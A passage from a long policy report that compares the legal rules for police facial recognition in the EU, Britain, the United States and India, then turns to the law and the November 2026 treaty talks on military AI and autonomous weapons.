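These limits would rule out much of what British police do with live facial recognition. Live cameras helped police catch David Cheneler, the sex offender, but his offence was breaching a court order, which is not on the EU's list of crimes. The EU's law would probably have prevented his arrest. Whether that makes it too strict depends on how much weight one gives to the millions of other people whose faces the cameras scanned.

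### The postponed duties

Three other provisions deal more directly with the errors that lead to wrongful arrests:

- **Article 14(5)** requires two competent people to verify a face match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.
- **Article 26(10)** requires police to get approval from a judge or another authority, at the latest within 48 hours, when they use retrospective facial recognition to search for a suspect or convicted person. They must record each use in the police file, and may not make a decision that harms someone based solely on the result.
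- **Article 27** requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, and to send the results to a regulator.

None of these duties generally applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most of the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems. The amendment kept the existing bans in Article 5. It also added two, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Article 5 separately makes a rights assessment a condition of using live facial recognition. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities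 until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, and until the end of 2030 for the EU's large border and visa databases.

Supporters of the delay said it would reduce burdens on business. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) agrees that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, but thinks the amendment only postponed the problem.

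Even after the duties begin, the exceptions will matter. If two reviewers each accept 30 per cent of wrong matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 9 per cent. But a country can exempt its police from the second check. Article 26(10) also does not require approval for the first identification of a potential suspect based on facts linked to the crime. The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit used a still image of an unknown thief, so it would probably have qualified for this exemption. The rule against relying solely on the search result might not have helped Williams either, because the detective also had a witness who had picked Williams from a line-up.

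The Act does not apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it does apply if police use the same software to find a shoplifter. This distinction is reasonable in principle, but it depends on agencies describing their purposes honestly, and outsiders may not know that a secret system exists.

### Enforcement in Sweden and Hungary

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a government could fine the company that sold a banned system but not the police force that used it.

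Regulators can act against police under older European laws. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview AI without permission. It also ordered the police to train staff and, where secrecy rules allowed, to tell people whose data they had sent to Clearview. The police therefore answered to an outside body, faced a penalty and had to notify some of those affected, although the fine was paid with public money.

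In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed a ban on Pride marches and extended police use of facial recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned march. Rights groups argued that this use of facial recognition broke Article 5 of the AI Act. But if police compare still images some time after a march, the search may count as retrospective, and the rules for retrospective searches in Article 26(10) do not apply yet. More than 100,000 people were reported to have marched in Budapest that June, and police later said they would not fine those who took part, perhaps more because of the size of the crowd than because of the AI Act.

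### From Bridges to the Metropolitan Police

Britain has no law written specifically for police facial recognition. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the Home Office described the present legal basis as a "patchwork" of common law, data protection and human rights law. The courts have developed many of the rules from these sources.

Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its cameras had probably scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points:

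1. The force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place cameras.
2. Its data protection impact assessment wrongly assumed that the scans did not infringe the right to privacy.
3. It had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, so it had breached its equality duty.

The court rejected Bridges's argument that the scans were disproportionate but declared that the force had acted unlawfully. It did not award damages or impose a permanent ban. The ruling still led South Wales Police to rewrite its policy and, with the Metropolitan Police, to commission the bias test that the National Physical Laboratory published in 2023. In its 2025 audit, the data protection regulator found that South Wales and Gwent Police had trained reviewers and formally assessed necessity and proportionality before each live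 deployment, according to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*.

The next major case was less successful. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped near London Bridge after a false alert, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy. In August 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, said the policy was unlawful because it was incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. The Commission then joined the case, Computer Weekly reported.

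The High Court dismissed the challenge on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the case concerned a policy adopted in September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson. The software had matched him with a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give fingerprints.

The judges rejected the claimants' argument that the policy let police put cameras across large parts of London, because the policy allows only three kinds of deployment: at hotspots for crime or missing people, for protective security, such as at major events, and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and consider its effect on rights, including whether it might deter people from protesting. The judges said this was very different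 from relying on an officer's hunch.

The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it broke the equality duty, which was one of the grounds on which Bridges had won. The court said that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The court therefore did not need to decide how police should respond to figures such as the eight out of ten false alerts that concerned Black people. Page (2026) also notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions open. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

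Bridges and Thompson show that a court can make police write down clear limits, but police can then expand their use of facial recognition within those limits. Two months after the ruling, the Metropolitan Police announced that it would put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

### Britain's proposed law

In November 2026, after a ten-week consultation that closed in February, the Home Office announced a plan for a new law on police use of facial recognition. The department's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says police would have to use the technology proportionately and only when intelligence suggests wanted people could be present. Independent testers would check it for bias, and forces would have to follow a statutory code of practice. A new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction against a force that broke the rules,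 but only in extreme cases.

The watchdog would combine and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, according to the government's full response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). This could make it clearer who is in charge. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also noted that practice differed between the forces he had observed. Parliament had not yet received the bill when he wrote on 17 November.

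Supporters cite the pilot in Croydon, where more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The Home Office says overall crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year. It gives no comparison with similar areas without cameras, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the technology. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, expects live facial recognition to make people safer, provided an officer makes the final decision and there is independent oversight.

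The Home Office also reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaches. These checks may have protected people, but the other 79, about 92 per cent, were not arrested for a breach. Better face matching would not reduce that figure, because the software had correctly identified people on the list.

Critics disagree about what should replace the current rules. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* recommends a law inspired by the EU's AI Act, with independent authorisation and a short list of permitted purposes. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against copying the Act, whose safeguards it considers vague and easy to avoid. The Act's exceptions for police support Statewatch's view, but Liberty is right that Britain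 lacks one of the Act's stronger protections, which requires someone outside the police to approve live facial recognition. The lawyer Asress Gikay prefers general rules in an act of Parliament and detailed ones in secondary legislation, which ministers could update more easily as the technology changes.

Scotland has had a statutory code for police biometrics since 2022 and has not yet used live facial recognition, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*.

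Using facial recognition for immigration checks raises the question of who is responsible for the watchlist. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that Home Office documents describe using live facial recognition to enforce immigration rules. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that errors in official records could get people wrongly flagged. For example, an officer could correctly match a woman's face to a record that wrongly lists her as having no right to stay. The department that keeps the record would have made the error, so checking her face again would not help her.

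British regulators sometimes use their powers against police. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice for privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for sharing information about retail crime (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*). An enforcement notice requires changes, and ignoring one can lead to a fine. The case did not involve facial recognition, but the regulator could take similar action over a wrongful match if a force broke data protection law.

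### American federal agencies

The main American rule for federal agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, a category presumed to include many police uses, such as identifying suspects. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using systems that fell short. National security systems are exempt.

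An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular use. The officer must find in writing that the requirement would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to the budget office, publish a summary and review the decision each year. The conditions are sensible, but the officer works for the agency seeking the waiver.

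Mobile Fortify, the app that immigration agents use to scan faces, was an early test of the memorandum. In an inventory published in January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security classed the app as high-impact and said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using it since May 2025. ICE was still working on its impact assessment and monitoring plans. The deadline for compliance had not yet passed, so ICE could argue that it had not broken the rule. But agents had already used the app on a large scale, and a later assessment could not protect the people they had scanned. A person whom the app misidentifies also cannot sue simply because an agency ignored the memorandum.

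### Cities that ban and then allow

American cities and states can set stricter limits on their own police than the federal government does. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using facial recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. Some places later loosened or reversed their bans as crime rose and supporters of the technology argued that police were missing useful leads. Vermont changed its ban in 2021 to allow searches in child sexual exploitation cases. Virginia largely banned local police from using the technology in 2021 but allowed it again, with limits, a year later.

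New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020. In 2022 it allowed the technology for violent crimes, on condition that police reported its use to the city council. In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that police had been receiving live alerts for two years from a private network of more than 200 facial recognition cameras. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests that did not appear in the reports to the council, so the council learned about them from journalists. Shortly before the article was published, the police chief had paused the alerts while the department reviewed whether they complied with city rules.

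Police in some US cities have got around bans on facial recognition by using searches run by other agencies. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force. A ban still makes searches less convenient and probably reduces their number. But unless it also covers requests to other agencies, the searches may be run by a force that is not accountable to the city's voters.

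### The Detroit settlement

The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 went beyond compensation. Under its terms, Detroit police:

- may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a search followed directly by a photo line-up;
- may not put someone in a line-up because of a search unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime;
- must tell the judge about weaknesses in the search when they apply for a warrant, such as a poor image;
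- must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour;
- must audit the cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce these terms for four years, until mid-2028. The second term is the most valuable because it addresses the risk that a line-up can repeat the software's mistake. It would have required the detective to find other evidence against Williams before showing his picture to a witness.

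The agreement binds only Detroit's police department, though. Detectives elsewhere can still do what it forbids, unless state law or department policy prevents it. The terms alone are also not evidence that wrongful arrests have fallen. That would require figures on how many searches led to arrests before and after the settlement, and how many of those arrests were mistaken.

### Suing an officer or an agent

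Victims elsewhere have to bring their own lawsuits. A federal civil rights law, usually called section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Officials can reply that the right was not clearly established, which is hard to disprove when few courts have ruled on the technology. The November 2026 decision not to dismiss Osorio's suit in Kentucky may help change this. A victim can also sue a city, which cannot use this defense, but must show that the city's policy or custom, rather than one officer's mistake, caused the violation.

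Federal agents are harder to sue, because section 1983 covers officials acting under state law. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims against federal agents in *Bivens* in 1971 but has since narrowed them almost to nothing. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it refused to let an innkeeper near the Canadian border sue a Border Patrol agent who had allegedly thrown him to the ground. The majority said Congress should usually decide whether to create such remedies.

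A victim can instead sue the federal government for some wrongs, including false arrest by law enforcement officers. But no agent is personally liable in such a suit, and the government may claim an exception for policy decisions, such as the choice of an app's threshold. Victims also have difficulty getting a court order against future scans. Under *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), someone harmed by officers must show a real and immediate threat of being harmed in the same way again. A person stopped on the street can rarely prove that an agent will soon stop them again.

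### India

Police in India use facial recognition widely and face fewer specific limits. After riots in Delhi in February 2020, Amit Shah, the home minister, told parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people, using data that included voter cards and driving licences. In 2022 Delhi police said, in reply to a public records request, that they treated a similarity score of 80 per cent as a positive match. They said they would also seek other evidence for lower scores, so someone who scored below the threshold could remain under investigation.

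India's constitution protects privacy, and in 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that any interference must have a legal basis, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate. But the 2023 data protection law exempts much of the data processing that police do to investigate crime, and it lets the government exempt whole agencies on grounds such as public order.

S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, has tried to use the constitutional right. Police stopped him in 2021 during a pandemic lockdown, told him to remove his mask and photographed him. He asked them why, got no reply, and petitioned the state's high court, which in January 2022 asked the government to respond. Years passed without a ruling, and police could keep scanning faces in the meantime.

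### Which rules change what police do?

| Rule | Who answers to whom | Possible consequence | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on live recognition | Police to a judge or independent authority | Refusal of permission, deletion of data | Little so far |
| Bridges ruling | A police force to an appeal court | A declaration of illegality | New policy, bias testing, trained reviewers |
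| M-25-21 | An agency to its own AI officer and the White House | An order to stop using the system | ICE used its app before finishing the assessment |
| City bans | Police to a council | Mostly political | Some officers went to other agencies |
| Detroit settlement | A police department to a federal court | Court orders | New rules and an audit, but no proof of fewer wrongful arrests |

Internal policies seem to be the weakest kind of rule. The Washington Post found arrests made without independent evidence, most of which broke the departments' own rules. Those rules set out what officers should do but gave outsiders no reason to check. Police in Arvada, by contrast, disclosed every face search under Colorado's law. One city is not much evidence, but a defence lawyer can use a disclosure rule in every case without waiting for a regulator to investigate.

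The evidence of changed procedures is strongest for Bridges and the Detroit settlement. Each court case concerned specific failures by one police force, so it was easy to tell whether the force had responded. But both claimants were determined, had lawyers from a campaign group and knew that police had used the technology. Most people have neither such lawyers nor that knowledge, so courts alone will probably address only a small share of mistakes.

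The EU's postponed rules would require police to record each retrospective facial recognition search in the case file and show the file to a regulator on request. If police keep these records properly, the regulator could identify people who never learned why officers came to their door. But the regulator may find only that a search needed no approval if countries use the exceptions widely.

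## Rules for armed force

The EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military purposes, but armies must still follow the law of armed conflict. The main rules of that law on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its basic rules still bind them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. These rules apply to every attacker and weapon, so a commander who uses software must follow them.

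### The law of attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage. If there is doubt about whether a school is being used this way, Article 52 of the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

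Software can hide such doubt. An officer who sees the label "military facility" may not know that the record behind it is ten years old, and so has no reason to apply the presumption. A commander therefore needs to know how old and reliable the information behind a label is. The law sets no maximum error rate. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time may be good enough to decide where to send a surveillance drone, but a commander can infer little from that average about whether a particular man is a combatant.

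Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but it can't calculate how many deaths would be excessive, because the law gives no formula for weighing lives against a military gain such as destroying a radar station. Whether an attack is proportionate can also change after the weapon is launched. In the earlier example, Major Hale sent out a weapon to patrol a road for a day. A judgement that was sound in the morning could be wrong by the afternoon if refugees started using the road.

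Proportionality covers bystanders, but it is less settled whether it also covers people whom a weapon mistakes for its target. If it does, Hale had to weigh an average of 0.7 wrongly attacked lorries (140 × 0.005) against the value of stopping the rocket launchers.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so better software can make the duty stricter. A commander whose system can compare old and new satellite images in seconds would struggle to justify skipping that check for lack of time. The duty to cancel is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, but it lands within a minute or two, whereas Hale's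 weapon searched for targets all day.

These duties fall on people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) notes that the protocol addresses some of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can do technical work, such as measuring a vehicle's speed, but a person must decide whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision. A software recommendation is therefore not a defence by itself, but it may help show that a mistake was reasonable.

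Article 36 of the protocol also requires states to review whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out such reviews as a matter of policy. The wording could cover software that recommends targets, but each state decides whether to review it and usually keeps the results secret. Malik and colleagues note that no state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Software that changes also needs more than one review. If an update alters what a detector recognises as a launcher, the army is using a different system from the one its lawyers approved.

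### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack, so Hale's choice of road, target type and duration might satisfy it.

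The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and a weapon should stop or request instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Some weapons do not need this approval, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can waive it for others in cases of urgent military need.

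These procedures largely do not cover decision-support software. A weapon that highlights possible targets counts as semi-autonomous if its operator chooses which to attack, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior approval. A planning system such as Maven is not a weapon, so it does not need this approval either. An army could therefore need several senior officials to approve one autonomous drone, but not software that proposes 1,000 targets a day.

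A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would narrow this gap. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, the bill would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that influence planning, target development, the choice of munitions and recommendations to attack. The directive is only an internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of any change.

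### The case for a treaty and the case against

The Red Cross wants binding international rules. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* dates its recommendations to May 2021, and it still makes the same three proposals:

- **A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.** People who cannot foresee what a weapon will attack cannot judge whether using it is lawful.
- **A ban on autonomous weapons that target people.** A soldier becomes protected on surrendering or being badly wounded, and a sensor may not recognise this. A radar station cannot surrender.
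- **Limits on all other autonomous weapons.** Defense One (2021) reported that these would restrict how long and where armies use them, for instance to places without civilians, and would require human supervision that allows "timely intervention and deactivation".

Armies already observe many of these limits. The ICRC's 2025 paper reports that they generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a person supervises almost all of them. Landmines are the main exception. But the ICRC fears that armies will abandon these practices as they buy swarms and "loitering" munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. States also disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, which is the main reason the ICRC gives for writing new rules.

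In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued for a non-binding document, which states could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal restrictions. Russia holds that existing law already governs these weapons and that any talks must take states' defence interests into account, according to the legal news site Jurist.

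A weapon that can tell a tank from a bus may well be safer than unguided artillery, but that is no argument against banning weapons whose behaviour their users can't predict. The states that say existing law is enough also disagree about what that law requires, which weakens their claim.

A more practical objection is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the main military powers stay out, it will restrict the countries that least need restricting. For example, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines negotiated the 1997 treaty outside the usual UN forum. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, five European members that border Russia announced that they were leaving.

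### The November 2026 review conference

The usual forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and a separate protocol for each type of weapon. One protocol, agreed in 1995, banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2017. Its 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

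The experts adopted their elements in September 2026. They called for a responsible human chain of command, limits on target types, duration and area, a way to deactivate weapons where feasible, and measures against automation bias. They also agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But the text included neither of the ICRC's bans, although the one on unpredictable weapons had wide support. The experts' definition excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing. It would therefore cover Hale's weapon but not the strike that Lieutenant Brandt approved, and probably not the attack on the school in Minab.

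In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to urge the convention's parties to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The most detailed account of its final document comes from a Japanese news site, in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which compares the result with the main proposals:

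| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A binding protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
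| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The seven states argued that the open questions belonged in negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The parties at the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites reports by Politico and NPR that Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks continued informally. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

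Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened overnight. A plan for a protocol became a plan for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. The experts will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

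Politico mainly blames Russia for preventing a treaty mandate, while Jurist names both Russia and the United States. The final document does not identify the states that objected. The American working paper and the October vote show that the United States opposed a binding text. The evidence that Russia refused the word "negotiate" comes from journalists' accounts of closed meetings. Most likely, both governments opposed a treaty and Russia made the final objections. No one can know whether the United States would have accepted negotiations if Russia had dropped its objections.

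Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

The decision creates no new legal duties for any army. The experts will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report in 2028. Their report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They must decide this by consensus, so any state can block a binding protocol at that stage too.

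Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". It is some progress, because the experts will now draft an instrument rather than a list of elements. But the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Løvold concludes that states that want protection from these weapons will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could do so through the General Assembly, where decisions are made by majority vote and no state has a veto. However, the states that used the veto would probably not join the treaty.

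### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

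China's written account was more general. It said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was not a treaty, but both governments included it in their written accounts, so each could quote the other's words.

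Bessent's version would be hard to enforce even if it were written down. Brandt was "involved" in the strike on the lorry after looking at a blurred picture for 20 seconds. A useful agreement would have to specify what the person must be able to see and decide, and how the other country could check this. Neither government is likely to let its rival inspect its targeting software. Even so, exchanging written definitions would reduce the risk that the two armies mean different things by human control.

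### Telling the legislature

Most of these rules concern how an army should attack, but other proposals would require it to explain its attacks. Malik and colleagues want governments to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising the use of an offensive autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that the government had identified the responsible unit and commander and had assessed proportionality. It would also describe the targets and the foreseeable harm, but leave out the underlying intelligence.

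Officials could easily satisfy such a rule with an empty summary. The committee could therefore hold a closed session to question the people who carried out the review, then publish a censored finding. Malik and colleagues argue that a lie is harder to keep up under repeated questioning than in a document, though they know of no direct test of this in secret oversight.

American law already imposes similar duties. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of certain lethal operations outside areas of active hostilities, and a 2024 law requires it to report regularly on the autonomous weapons it has approved.

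Applying the proposal to targeting software would require changes. Malik and colleagues exclude systems in which a person approves each attack, so the proposal would not cover Maven. The 72-hour deadline would also be too long for a large campaign. At the average rate of American strikes in Iran, forces would have hit about 1,000 targets before it passed. Notifying the committee of each strike would overwhelm it. If the committee instead received a notice for each new use of a system, stating the staffing and minimum review time for each target, legislators could question those arrangements before most of the strikes took place.

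### A pause after grave harm

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm, even without proof of a crime, should trigger a temporary suspension of the relevant AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of its data and of how people approved the attack, and a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team may stop releasing new features once a service has exceeded an agreed level of failure.

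Timing mattered in the Minab case because the strike took place on the first day of a 38-day campaign, and officials reportedly knew within days how the mistake had happened. If the strikes were spread evenly, a pause after one week would have come before about 80 per cent of them. But suspending Maven alone would have left the outdated record in the database, where planners could still have found it. A better rule would stop attacks on all targets with similarly old records until someone had rechecked those records.

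Commanders would object that an enemy could exploit the rule by inventing casualties or putting civilians beside military targets. They could also argue that whatever replaces a suspended system might be worse, since tired staff working from paper lists also make mistakes. Both objections are reasons to keep any suspension narrow and short and to have an independent panel judge the evidence. They are weaker against an inquiry, because it does not stop anyone from fighting.

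Independent inquiries into air strikes are possible but can be very slow. In 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosions killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government later appointed an outside committee, which published its report in January 2025, nearly ten years after the strike, and criticised the reliance on allies' intelligence. The Minab investigation was much faster, but the public has not seen its findings.

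### Paying the victims

Reparations for breaking the law of war usually go to another state, but American forces can make voluntary payments to civilians they harm, without admitting fault. In 2019 Congress authorized the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on these payments. A full year's budget would provide about $19,000 for each of the 157 people killed at Minab and leave nothing for the wounded. The Dutch government spent about €4 million on projects in Hawija rather than paying individual victims.

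Requiring states to pay families even without proof of fault, as with Crootof's war torts, would help the families but would also give the army a reason not to find mistakes, or to classify the dead as combatants. Someone outside the army would therefore have to decide who counts as a civilian, and they would need access to the strike records and the power to hear from the family.
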